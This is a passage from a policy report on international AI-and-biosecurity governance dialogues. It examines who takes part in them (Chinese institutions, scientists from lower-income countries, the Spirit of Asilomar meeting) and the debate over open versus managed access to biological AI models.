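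Tsinghua IIIS, the computer science institute that Yao heads, reports that the scientists and governance experts at the meeting drafted and signed the statement over the three days. By this account, the Chinese participants helped draft it, though nobody has said who wrote which part. No source reports that the Chinese endorsers of INHR's text helped draft that text.

The original is in English, and the official Chinese translation that Tsinghua AIR printed beside it differs from it in places. The English text ends with a warning that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese text gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The footnotes defining "non-state actors" also differ. The English footnote lists individuals, criminal groups and other nongovernmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI, and the Chinese one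 refers to actors without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology or money. The recommendations themselves match closely, so the most likely cause is a hurried translation or one made from an earlier draft. Even so, officials in Beijing and London who read the text in their own languages would get different ideas of the stakes.

Tsinghua IIIS's announcement includes a list of signatories, so London was more open than Beijing. Neither Tsinghua institute breaks the signatories down by country or field. Both name the same four, the founders, who are all computer scientists. The nearest guide to the rest is the set of names that IDAIS published for its first three meetings:

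| Meeting | Signatories | From China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 13 | 52% |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | 36% |

The Beijing and Venice figures include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister whom IDAIS lists without an institution. The Chinese share of signatories was highest when the meeting was in China. If London resembled the two earlier European meetings, between a fifth and a little over a third of its signatories came from Chinese institutions.

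None of the 47 people IDAIS names across the three meetings is listed with a post in biology, medicine or biosecurity. The organisers may have recruited some biologists for London, where biological misuse was one of two main subjects, but both Tsinghua accounts describe the participants only as scientists, mainly in AI, and governance experts. The statement's claims about viruses and laboratory work may therefore rest more on published studies than on the signatories' own expertise.

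### The working group on evaluation practice

NTI and Concordia AI launched their working group on evaluation practice in August 2026. NTI draws the group's members from Chinese, American, British and EU organisations that create or run biological capability evaluations, which test how well an AI system performs tasks that might help someone misuse biology. As co-convener, Concordia AI participates at a higher level than any other Chinese organisation in NTI's forum, although NTI does the vetting.

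The group's terms are unusually explicit. It does not publish its membership, and it meets by invitation under the Chatham House Rule. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a general level. NTI rules out exact prompts, ways around a model's safeguards, model weights, source code, unpublished test questions or results, and laboratory protocols. It also rules out confidential material, even with the names removed.

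The documents under discussion are public, but the meetings are private so that participants can speak candidly. A scientist can admit to colleagues that their employer's published test is poor, which they might not do if the press could quote them by name.

The rule is probably this strict for legal reasons. Members may not exchange "technical data or technology", among other things. This is the language of American export controls, which generally do not apply to published information. NTI does not give this as its reason, but limiting exchanges to public information would spare American and Chinese members a good deal of doubt about what they can say to each other.

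A group with these terms can still do useful work. Suppose institutes in Shanghai and London test how well the same open-weight model troubleshoots experiments, and the Shanghai institute reports a much higher score. The scores could differ because the Shanghai testers set the model's reasoning effort to "max" and let it search the internet, while the London testers set it to "high" and did not allow searches. NTI notes that testers do not always report such settings. The group plans to produce common definitions, a research agenda, and a shared reporting template that would include these settings.

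Members can also outline a study in general terms and then run it separately at home. Two institutes could follow the same published design without exchanging confidential information, then publish results that others can compare. This is probably the best way to work around the restrictions.

In another planned exercise, participants all receive the same finding, real or invented, and say what they would do about a model's safeguards or release. If Chinese and American participants answer differently, the discussion should show whether they read the evidence differently, have different attackers in mind or accept different levels of risk. Governments would want to know this before an emergency, and the exercise requires no secret data.

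The group cannot discover what a company chooses not to publish, and a member who knew of an alarming unpublished result would have to keep quiet about it. The group won't test or certify models, audit a developer's safety policy or decide whether a model should be released, and its reporting conventions will be voluntary. Better test reports also would not establish how dangerous a model is, because none of these evaluations measures biological risk directly, according to NTI.

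The working group's comparisons also depend on how much Chinese and Western testers publish. According to Concordia AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that tests AI models, has usually published its results without naming the models. The working group could compare the academy's methods with those of other testers, but it could not check a score against another laboratory's result for the same model.

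### Who is missing from the lists

The signatories of NTI's statement include Anjali Gopal of the AI developer Anthropic and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, an American maker of synthetic DNA. Both industries would have to apply safeguards, but no one from a Chinese company in either industry signed. INHR's list has no Chinese AI developer or DNA supplier, and CACDA is the only Chinese institution on the joint statement. None of the three includes anyone from China's disease-control agencies or armed forces.

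The gap matters in practice because a biosafety centre can recommend safeguards for synthesis and open-weight models but cannot carry them out. Synthesis companies screen the orders they receive, and developers decide whether to release open-weight models.

Leaders of Chinese companies have signed IDAIS statements before, so London may be an exception. The signatories in Beijing in 2024 included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, who runs the AI company RealAI. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. The Beijing statement proposed a ban on AI systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, so these companies' leaders had already accepted the concern in general terms.

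Some institutions missing from the lists may still have taken part. NTI says that people from industry attended the Beijing dialogue. INHR's dialogue includes private-sector professionals and retired generals, and China is one of the participating countries, but INHR doesn't say which countries sent generals. The evaluation working group must have at least one Chinese organisation that builds or runs tests, which could be a developer. NTI doesn't mention government or military participants in its description of the Beijing dialogue. If that description is complete, disease-control officials and serving officers did not attend.

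### Why they might be missing

Some Chinese companies have taken part in AI safety discussions abroad, so a general reluctance to do so would not explain much. Alibaba and the Chinese government both attended the 2023 British summit, according to the attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*. Xiao Yajun of Huawei is named in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange that Singapore organised that May. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments at home by early 2025. Governments hosted the British and Singaporean meetings, which covered AI safety in general. A company might reasonably be warier of a private American organiser and a statement about biological weapons.

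The organisers may not have invited Chinese companies. They recruit largely through people they know, and none of the interviewees named in the report that led to NTI's forum worked in China. This explanation is weaker for NTI's statement, because anyone who asks can sign it, though a Chinese company would first have to know that.

Organisers may also have invited Chinese institutions that declined. No public record shows a Chinese institution declining an invitation to an AIxBio forum, but some companies are selective even at home. DeepSeek was absent from the second round of Chinese safety commitments in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. A developer that stays out of a pledge run by Chinese institutions is unlikely to join one run from Washington. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an institution declined or was excluded. DigiChina met the same problem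 when it asked why China was not in the international network of AI safety institutes. The organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have stayed out for fear of embarrassment.

Legal risk explains the working group's rules better than it explains a missing signature, because a public statement contains no controlled technology. China's new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in late October 2026, came too late to have affected any of these texts, but they may make companies more cautious about future meetings. The United States put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences on its export blacklist in 2021, which gives an American host a strong reason not to invite it.

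The absence of Chinese disease-control bodies is the most puzzling. Staff of public agencies elsewhere do sign such texts, and NTI's signatories include people from Nigeria's biotechnology agency and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Chinese officials may face tighter rules on what they sign abroad, or the organisers may have regarded AIxBio as a matter for AI and security specialists. People close to the Chinese state can discuss the subject publicly. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

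The organisers' own accounts directly support only one of these explanations, unpublished attendance, and only for industry in general. Some Chinese companies have quite likely listened, and perhaps spoken, without being named. Unnamed attendance is still the lowest level of participation, and it leaves no commitment that anyone could hold them to.

### Whether a few intermediaries are enough

Supporters of the present arrangement can point to the access it gives participants. After the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and IDAIS says the officials responded enthusiastically. Scientists held similar meetings in Shanghai the next year. Concordia AI sits in a group that drafts national standards, and it wrote a framework for managing AI risks with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. A foreign organisation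 that wrote to a ministry without an introduction would probably not get as far. People who meet repeatedly also learn which wording the other side can accept, as Tianjin and Johns Hopkins did in earlier talks that were not about AI.

Private channels matter more when official contact is limited. In spring 2026 NTI called Track II dialogues an important way for American and Chinese experts to communicate, though it also saw signs of official cooperation after the two countries' summit in May. China's AI regulator raised AIxBio risks in September, but no public evidence connects this to the forums.

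The objection is that well-connected people can make it look as if China has agreed to something. The same few names recur, with Concordia AI and the Tianjin centre on both INHR's and NTI's lists, and Yao on both the NTI and London statements. None of them can make a company screen its orders or hold back a model. NTI doesn't treat its dialogues as a substitute for government action. In *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026), NTI called on the two presidents to start work on AI and bioweapons themselves.

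Intermediaries may also give foreigners too uniform an idea of Chinese opinion. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school in Shanghai, have argued that open-source AI models do not urgently need regulation yet, although both scholars want a permanent centre to assess the risks. Concordia AI isn't hiding such views, since it reported this argument in its newsletter, but a forum that always invites the same few organisations is less likely to hear them directly from the people who hold them.

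Company signatures on an AIxBio statement might have changed less than the objection implies. Several Chinese developers signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, none of them had fulfilled those commitments by the second half of 2025, and companies elsewhere had a patchy record too.

The intermediaries are therefore better at bringing ideas into Chinese institutions than at showing that those institutions agree. The evaluation working group will be an early test of how well they bring ideas in. If a leading Chinese developer starts reporting its biological tests in the group's format, the arrangement will have changed that company's practice, even if the company never signed anything.

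## Scientists from lower-income countries: seats, roles and demands

CACDA co-convened the Beijing dialogue, and Concordia AI helps run a working group. No institution from a lower-income country is known to have had a comparable role in any of the main forums. Scientists and analysts from these countries mostly take part as members and signatories, and they come from very few places. NTI lists seven as members of its forum, and eight signed the statement it published in 2025. Five are in both groups, so there are ten people in total.

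| Person | Institution | Kind of work | Part in NTI's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyewale Tomori | Genomics centre at Redeemer's University, Nigeria | Virologist | Member; signed |
| Ayodotun Bobadoye | Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nigeria | Health-security nonprofit | Member; signed |
| Zakariyau Yusuf | Tech Governance Project, probably Nigeria | Technology policy | Member; signed |
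| Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo | National Biotechnology Research and Development Agency, Nigeria | Government agency | Signed |
| Suryesh Namdeo | Indian Institute of Science | Science policy | Member; signed |
| Ravi Panwar | United Services Institution of India | Retired general | Member |
| Lakshmy Ramakrishnan | Observer Research Foundation, India | Think-tank analyst | Signed |
| Santanu Dasgupta | 4NBIO, probably India | Not stated by NTI | Signed |
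| Maria Espona | ArgIQ, Argentina | Information quality | Member; signed |
| Lobna Ben Khelifa | Applied Science University, Jordan | University academic | Member |

Eight of the ten work in Nigeria or India, if the two probable placements are right. Tomori is the clearest example of a career pathogen researcher, and Judith Okolo is the only one at a government agency. At least four of the others work on policy or security. Few of the ten could tell a forum whether a proposed check would work in a laboratory in Ibadan or Amman.

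NTI does not say who chaired the forum's sessions or drafted its statement. Any of the ten may have done more than the table shows, but no public record places any of them above member or signatory on the participation scale.

INHR's dialogue has an even narrower base. Of the 13 countries whose experts take part, India is the only lower-income one, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Two organisations with links to lower-income countries endorsed the recommendations: the United Services Institution of India and CECIDE, a trade and development organisation that INHR lists under both Guinea and Switzerland. Both also co-sponsored the launch at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 12 December 2025. In its invitation, INHR (2025) credits the expert input to people from Europe, China, India, Russia and the United States. CECIDE may have commented on a draft, since INHR says it consulted its endorsers,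 but there is no sign that anyone in Guinea helped to write the recommendations.

The World Bank divides lower-income countries into low, lower-middle and upper-middle bands. In 2024–25 it classed Nigeria, India, Jordan and Guinea as lower-middle-income and Argentina as upper-middle-income. None of the people or organisations on NTI's and INHR's lists therefore came from a low-income country, a band of roughly two dozen states, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. NTI's unnamed members could include some from that band.

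### A wider spread of seats in Trieste

A meeting on AI in Trieste in February 2024, six weeks before NTI's forum first met in full, shows that a small expert group can draw on many more countries. The InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies behind the Tianjin guidelines, ran it as a rehearsal for a scientific advisory body that BWC members were considering. The 38 participants came from 32 countries, according to the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

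Several of them had real responsibilities. Peter Ahabwe, from an emergency health centre in Uganda, a low-income country, was a vice-chair. He ran one of the two discussion groups with a rapporteur from Iran. A vice-chair from Trinidad and Tobago ran the other with Maria Espona, who later joined NTI's forum. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria gave one of the three opening briefings, on how South Africans use AI to monitor pests and manage disease.

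The organisers had two advantages that NTI lacked. Their network already covered more than 100 countries, so they did not depend on personal contacts. The group also did not try to make recommendations, and seats are much easier to spread widely when participants do not have to agree on a policy. NTI did have a link to the group, though, as Nicole Wheeler, a co-author of the report that proposed NTI's forum, presented the report's findings to its members.

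### The Spirit of Asilomar

The largest effort to include scientists from poorer countries was the Spirit of Asilomar, held from 23 to 26 February 2025. Nobody from the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) took part in the 1975 Asilomar conference, according to *The Future of Biotech Governance* by the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB), an intergovernmental research organisation.

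Partly because of that absence, the scientists of 1975 concentrated on physical hazards and failed to foresee later disputes over crops and patents, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*. Countries in the Global South saw the problems differently and developed their own ways of governing the technology. Some of their governments contested intellectual property rights, and civil society groups consulted local farmers.

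The organisers of the 2025 meeting sought a broader group of participants. Rice University reports that Luis Campos, the Rice historian who led the planning, presented the project at a biotechnology institute in Addis Ababa before the meeting. The participants included social scientists, artists, regulators and members of Indigenous peoples as well as biologists.

#### Attendance by country

About 300 people from 25 countries attended the 2025 Asilomar conference, according to *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the Making Science Public blog. ICGEB counted 16 of its member states among those represented. Most ICGEB members are lower-income countries, but Italy and China also belong, so the figure does not show how many lower-income countries were represented. There seems to be no public breakdown of attendance by country.

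The seats were probably distributed very unevenly among countries. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended, wrote that most participants had trained and worked in the US biotechnology sector, though many were born elsewhere (Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*). If she is right, the other 24 countries shared fewer than 150 seats, an average of about six each. Margaret Karembu, who directs the ISAAA AfriCenter in Nairobi, described herself as "among the few Africans" there.

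At least one participant had ties to a low-income country. ICGEB names as participants Kassahun Tesfaye, the vice-president of its board of governors, who has headed Ethiopia's state biotechnology institute, and Nhlanhla Msomi, its governor for South Africa. Both are better described as officials than as working scientists.

#### Who led the discussions

Kosmehl wrote that attendees from the Global South had no part in organising or structuring the working groups. Karembu's account partly contradicts this, since she chaired a sub-theme on communication and community. Her group concluded that developers, scientists and the media had shaped public narratives about biotechnology more than the people meant to benefit from it. It recommended better science communication, simpler language and involving beneficiaries at every step of development.

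Kosmehl's description fits the more senior roles better. The four organisers pictured in Rice Magazine worked for American institutions, as did all seven people Rice University names as chairs of the themes on AI, pathogens and the release of engineered organisms. Jenny Molloy of ICGEB co-chaired the theme on biotechnology's future, which included Karembu's sub-theme. People from lower-income countries could therefore lead a discussion but seem to have had little say over which discussions took place.

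Another working group directly addressed inequality between North and South, asking what it would take "to reach equity in access and agency for shaping biotechnology". Karembu, who joined the group, reports that its priorities were global cooperation, equitable access and "responsive innovation". These are hard to disagree with, but they give a government little to act on because they leave open who would pay for access and which decisions the South would share in.

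#### The Next Generation Leaders

About a fifth of attendees were early-career researchers whom the organisers called Next Generation Leaders. Rice Magazine and Karembu count 60, and Kosmehl counts 50. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the group's discussions were among the most combative and dealt more with access and social questions than with technical details. In their opening statement, the researchers asked for as much energy to go into "accessible, equitable, and democratic social structures" as into the technology.

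Wasim Sajjad of Pakistan's National University of Medical Sciences is the best-documented example of a drafter from a lower-income country. He wrote a two-page primer on bioweapons and pathogen research. The Global Young Academy reports that he also helped define red lines for research and draft a statement on ethics and security.

Scientists from lower-income countries also helped to write an article on the meeting's lessons, published in *The Spirit of Asilomar* (Molla and colleagues, 2025). Three of its five authors work in India, Kenya and Indonesia. The Kenyan author was Karembu, and the other two were Next Generation Leaders.

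#### The 27 entreaties

The meeting did not end with a joint statement. Participants spent the next three months drafting and revising texts, and 27 reached the threshold for publication. They chose the word "entreaty" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

The subjects vary widely. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, and another proposes ways to judge the hazards of releasing engineered organisms. Two entreaties on conservation set out the arguments on each side. A video statement came from the track on Indigenous biotechnologies (Lee, Chen and Kong 2025, in *A Statement of Shared Stewardship*). A reflection on trust, reproduced in the MIT Media Lab's *On Trust*, calls the participants "our own collective bubble".

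The entreaty on AI matters most for AIxBio. It proposes data access levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that riskier models would carry tighter restrictions. It says these levels would not be enough on their own and suggests adding measures such as watermarks and checks on users' credentials. It also calls for a confidential log of orders for synthetic DNA. The three leads and the two co-authors whom Rice University names all work in the United States.

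The credential checks would most affect scientists at little-known institutions, who could lose access. Karembu attended some of the AI discussions and afterwards wanted clarity on who will "develop, own, and control" the next models. She also added "if any" when writing about the risks from AI-generated DNA sequences, so her priorities differed from those of a forum set up to reduce such risks.

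Making Science Public argues that the entreaties are weaker than the 1975 statement because nobody who signed one promised to do anything. The scientists of 1975 limited their own work, whereas the signatories of the entreaties ask others to act. The texts are still usable despite this difference, since a regulator could adopt data access levels whether or not the signatories had promised to observe them. The low threshold for publication is a larger problem, because an official reading the 27 texts cannot tell which ones the field would accept.

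A workshop at Stanford immediately after the meeting drew on its discussions to inform recommendations by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, according to the Hoover Institution. This was the meeting's first documented link to policy. ICGEB sent Molloy, so countries outside the OECD were at least indirectly represented.

#### A closed meeting?

Critics objected to how the organisers chose participants. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, called the meeting a closed-door event for 300 selected participants that took corporate interests into account. She took the lack of a joint statement as evidence of a rush forward "dominated by economic interests".

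The organisers did select the participants, but they did not keep the meeting secret. Reporters from *Science*, *Nature* and *The New York Times* attended, as did critics of the industry. Bossu's evidence on corporate influence is thin. She cites the article by Molla and colleagues without quoting it, and her account of the conversations comes from Kosmehl, so the two criticisms are not independent.

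Kosmehl's evidence is stronger because she attended the meeting. She describes sessions that turned into planning how to lobby ministers, and participants who wanted no regulation at all. When someone proposed refusing money from the US military's research agency, others laughed politely and one replied that there would be no projects left. An account in the Los Angeles Review of Books was more sympathetic to the meeting, but also reported few if any voices directly criticising the industry.

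Not everyone who spoke for the Global South shared these critics' concerns. Kosmehl complains of a participant who repeatedly opposed further rules on genetically modified organisms, arguing that the Global South deserved the technology. The Los Angeles Review of Books reported that there were campaigners from Africa and South America in favour of genetically modified crops, and critics from Europe and the United States. Karembu's own organisation promotes agricultural biotechnology. Conveners should not assume that inviting more people from lower-income countries will lead to more calls for caution.

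### What participants asked for

One participant at NTI's first meeting said that AI's benefits take investment, while its risks "will come for free". A country needs computers, trained staff and good data to design a vaccine with AI, but an engineered virus released abroad could reach it without any such investment. NTI does not name the speaker or their country, so the remark cannot be attributed to someone from a lower-income country.

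In December 2025, Geoffrey Otim, who founded the network SynBio Africa in Uganda, proposed that BWC members adopt a common safety framework for AI systems that design biological parts, with shared rules on filters, levels of access and developers' responsibilities. He also wanted the framework to "embed equity and capacity-building" so that the Global South could use safeguarded tools, according to *Panelists' Recommendations* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

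Cassidy Nelson of Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who also signed NTI's statement, suggested providing the access through Article X of the BWC, which encourages members to exchange equipment and information for peaceful purposes. Nelson wanted this to cover cloud computing and credits for using AI models over a secure connection. A laboratory in Kampala could then run a powerful model without buying expensive chips, and the developer would not have to release the model's weights. The laboratory would still depend on a foreign provider that could end the service.

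Some participants asked for training and facilities. In UNIDIR's *Panellists Recommendations* (2026), Julius Trajano, a researcher in Singapore, recommends permanent training programmes "tailored for Global South practitioners". Singapore is a high-income country, so he is asking on behalf of others in the region. At the Spirit of Asilomar, Next Generation Leaders favoured decentralised laboratories where communities could develop their own biotechnology.

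The same group called for "equitable benefit sharing" and "data sovereignty". Benefit sharing means that people who supply a genetic resource, such as a plant or a virus sample, receive part of what others gain from it. Data sovereignty would also give them control over the resource's genetic information. Both could affect AIxBio, because biological models are trained on genetic data collected all over the world.

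Scientists ask for a say over rules more often than they make any other demand, but they give the least detail about it. Modesta Abugu, who studied in Nigeria and now works in the United States, reported that participants at Asilomar kept asking "who gets to shape the biotech agenda?" (Abugu (2025)). Neither she nor Karembu specified a number of seats or a right to block a text. Participants in Trieste wanted codes of conduct to cover fair access for every region, and warned that AI could "deepen disparity" between countries with different resources. They also recorded a concern that controlled access might limit international cooperation.

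### What keeps people away

Organisers rarely publish who declined an invitation or why, so most of the evidence on barriers is indirect. Money is an obvious barrier, since a flight from Lagos to California can cost a junior scientist several months' salary. Kosmehl needed a grant to attend. Rice's synthetic biology institute sponsored six graduate students and four scholars, whom Rice Magazine describes as coming from the southern United States. Other sponsors may have paid for people from further away, but the public accounts include no examples.

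Nigerian, Kenyan and Indian citizens need a visa to attend a meeting in California or London, which adds cost and uncertainty. None of the published accounts mentions a visa refusal. Online meetings avoid the need for a visa, and NTI held its first full meeting online.

Unpaid time probably matters more for drafting than for attendance. Writing the entreaties took three months after the meeting ended. A researcher at a policy institute might count this writing as part of the job, while a lecturer with large classes would have to do it in the evenings. Organisers could pay for the work, which would cost far less than flying in more people for three days.

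Nigeria and India may supply eight of NTI's ten names partly because universities and governments in both countries work largely in English, as do these forums. NTI's existing contacts could explain the pattern equally well. Even fluent speakers can struggle with specialist vocabulary, and Abugu wrote that scientific jargon can hide who gets to ask questions and whose concerns count.

The best-documented barrier for scientists from lower-income countries is the lack of AI developers at home. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent. ("Global Majority" is their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.) They also report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, against 67 per cent worldwide, and that companies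 in richer countries attract talented researchers by offering higher pay and better equipment.

Only organisations that build or run evaluations can join NTI and Concordia AI's working group on evaluation practice. The group draws on four jurisdictions, none of which is a lower-income country. It also leaves out Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, so wealth alone doesn't explain which jurisdictions are included.

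The condition makes sense for the group's technical work, because someone who has never run an evaluation would struggle to say which settings a reporting template should include. It makes less sense for the planned exercise in which members say how they would respond to a worrying test result. A Nigerian public health official could answer as well as an engineer, and might have more to say about what happens if a dangerous model stays available.

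### Whether seats should follow capability or exposure

Some people would give seats to the most capable countries because a few companies in a few countries build the strongest models. Only those companies can add safeguards before release, and they know what the models can do. On this view, a small group of people with that knowledge can share technical detail and finish quickly, while a forum with 100 countries may still be discussing its agenda when the next model comes out.

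"Capability" in this argument usually means AI capability, which is only part of the subject. Tomori's centre in Nigeria specialises in the genomics of infectious disease, and Ahabwe worked in emergency health operations. A forum on biological risk needs such knowledge, and much of it comes from places that deal with dangerous outbreaks more often than London or San Francisco. Open-weight models weaken the argument further, because people can use and alter them in countries that could never have afforded to train them.

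Choosing participants by capability can also perpetuate the gap. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which the countries that lead in AI write the standards, which helps them keep their lead. INHR, for example, recommends that governments develop or oversee the ability to test highly capable models for dangerous uses, but does not recommend that anyone help countries that lack the money or staff. If seats depend on capability, a government that cannot build this ability would not qualify for one.

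The argument from exposure is that people should have a say over risks they will bear. An engineered pandemic could reach every country, and those with few hospital beds and little money for vaccines would probably suffer most. According to IT-Online, a South African technology site, the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least influence on its rules. That claim is about AI in general, and nobody appears to have compared countries' exposure to AI-related biological risks with the number of seats they hold in these forums.

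However, exposure to a pandemic is a poor basis for choosing who attends a small meeting. If everyone is exposed, a convener with 25 places still has to choose among them. Being vulnerable also does not give a person useful knowledge about models or microbes. The United Nations avoids this problem by using two bodies. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity (UN News, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, gives every government an equal seat. Around the time of that meeting, Secretary-General Guterres said that a lack of computing power must not exclude countries from AI (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*).

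Exposure to the rules is easier to define than exposure to a pandemic. Scientists who might fail a managed-access check can say which documents their universities issue and how long approval would take. A convener can identify these scientists, and, fairness aside, their evidence would improve the advice.

Research on participation supports parts of both arguments but does not settle the dispute. Okolo and Raji document unequal resources and an unequal role in governance, but they do not test whether wider membership produces safer rules. The World Economic Forum (2025) warns that risks "will multiply" if only a handful of countries shape the rules. This is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a finding. Events after 1975 give it some support, since countries with no seat at Asilomar made their own arrangements. However, those disputes were mainly about crops and patents, and a country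 excluded from talks on biological weapons might behave differently.

The case for capability is strongest in narrow technical work, such as agreeing how to report a test. It is much weaker when a forum advises on who may use a model or whether a developer should release it, because those decisions affect people far from any developer. The Trieste meeting also suggests that the choice is less stark than it sounds, because its organisers found qualified people in 32 countries, including a Ugandan who could run half the discussion.

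## Advocates of open science and open models

Several groups have an interest in AI tools that anyone can download for free, including scientists in poorly funded laboratories, well-funded protein designers in Seattle, Chinese AI developers and people who dislike a few companies controlling AI. Their members often want different kinds of openness. Some want researchers to publish their methods and code so that others can check a result. Others want developers of biological models to release the whole model, including its weights (the trained parameters). Still others want general-purpose models with open weights. A person can hold one of these positions and reject the other two.

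### Publishing methods and code

AlphaFold3 is Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on it without the model's code. Ten scientists objected in an open letter, which more than 650 others endorsed. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, explains that one of the ten had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Other scientists could use the model only through a web server that allowed ten predictions a day. They could not test it on new drug-like molecules, although one of the paper's central claims was that the model could handle them. Rewriting the program from the published outline would have taken months, and nobody could have been sure that the copy worked like the original.

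Reproducibility is the strongest argument for open publication, because readers who cannot test a result have to take it on trust. Wankowicz and colleagues, who did not discuss biosecurity, also worried that the cost of training models was moving research into companies.

After more than 500 people had endorsed the letter, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The campaign for openness ended in a form of managed access. Anyone can now use a version of the model online, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI (Carter and Butchello, 2026).

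Some scientists publish their work but withhold part of it. A study in *Science* tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past synthesis screening, and Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity foundation, set up tiered access to its data and tools. Other researchers can check the work once they have shown who they are.

### Releasing biological models

People who download a model can adapt it as well as check it. Scientists used the open code of AlphaFold2 to develop new methods for designing proteins. Users also find and fix bugs. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), an NTI report based on interviews with more than 20 experts, gives a practical reason for releasing models openly. Academic laboratories get little or no money to maintain a finished project, and running a model for outside users can be too expensive for them. An openly released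 model remains available after the grant ends and the staff leave.

Defensive research is probably the best argument for releasing biological models in particular. Scientists use the same kinds of tools and data to design vaccines, develop diagnostic tests and track outbreaks. If a laboratory in Dakar had the necessary computers and expertise, it could adapt a downloaded model to its own samples of an unfamiliar virus the same day, without asking a foreign company for permission or sending it patient data.

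Rules written for chatbots may not suit biological design tools. These tools take less computing power to train than chatbots do, and developers often release them openly, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). A rule that applied only to the largest training runs could therefore fail to cover a university's model.

### Releasing general-purpose models

The main argument for open general-purpose models is that users don't have to depend on the few companies that build the most capable models. A university with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if a company raises its prices, changes its models or withdraws from the country. The university can also adapt its copy to a local language.

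Some advocates add that the biological case for limits is weak. In *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, a critic checked the biorisk citations in a policy paper that described some highly capable models as too dangerous to release openly. The critic looked for evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily find elsewhere, and that attackers are stopped by a lack of information rather than a lack of materials or laboratory skill. In the critic's view, none of the citations showed both, and the best were statements from Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see.

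The two tests are sensible, and researchers have since run experiments on the first. The critic's comparison of harms and benefits is less convincing. The essay compares the five deaths in the 2001 anthrax attacks with the lives that faster cancer cures might save, but forum participants worry mainly about a pandemic, which could kill millions.

### The case for limits

The strongest argument for limits is that nobody can reverse an open release. A developer who restricts access at first can relax it later, but one who publishes the weights and then discovers a dangerous capability can do very little, because copies will remain in circulation. Carter and colleagues add that users could remove some safeguards from an open model by deleting a few lines of code. When the risk is uncertain, waiting keeps more options open, though it also delays useful research.

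Few people in this debate want to close everything. Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk, with different rules for downloading a model and for using it through an API, an interface that lets people run the model without getting its weights.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
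| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

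An API could even widen access, because users need neither powerful computers nor much programming skill. Its host can also watch for suspicious use.

The experts whom Carter and Butchello consulted said that legitimacy checks often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They also said that foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. NTI has acknowledged that limited access may also make it harder for outsiders to see what a model can do, which complicates decisions about governing it.

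A narrower proposal from February 2026 would restrict data instead of models. Most biological data would stay open, and only legitimate researchers could get the most worrying pathogen data, according to Euronews (2026). Moritz Hanke, one of the researchers behind it, called this "one of the most promising avenues for risk reduction" at a time when open-weight biological models are already widespread.

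The proposal would work best for data that scientists have not yet generated, since much pathogen data is already public. Many of the experts in Carter and colleagues' report doubted that leaving data out of training would stop a model from producing harmful designs, because biological models are meant to perform well on problems they have not seen before. Developers who removed broad groups of protein shapes from one model's training data found that it still predicted those shapes fairly well. However, that experiment tested predictions of protein structure, and predicting how a changed virus behaves may be harder.

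### The 2024 protein-design commitments

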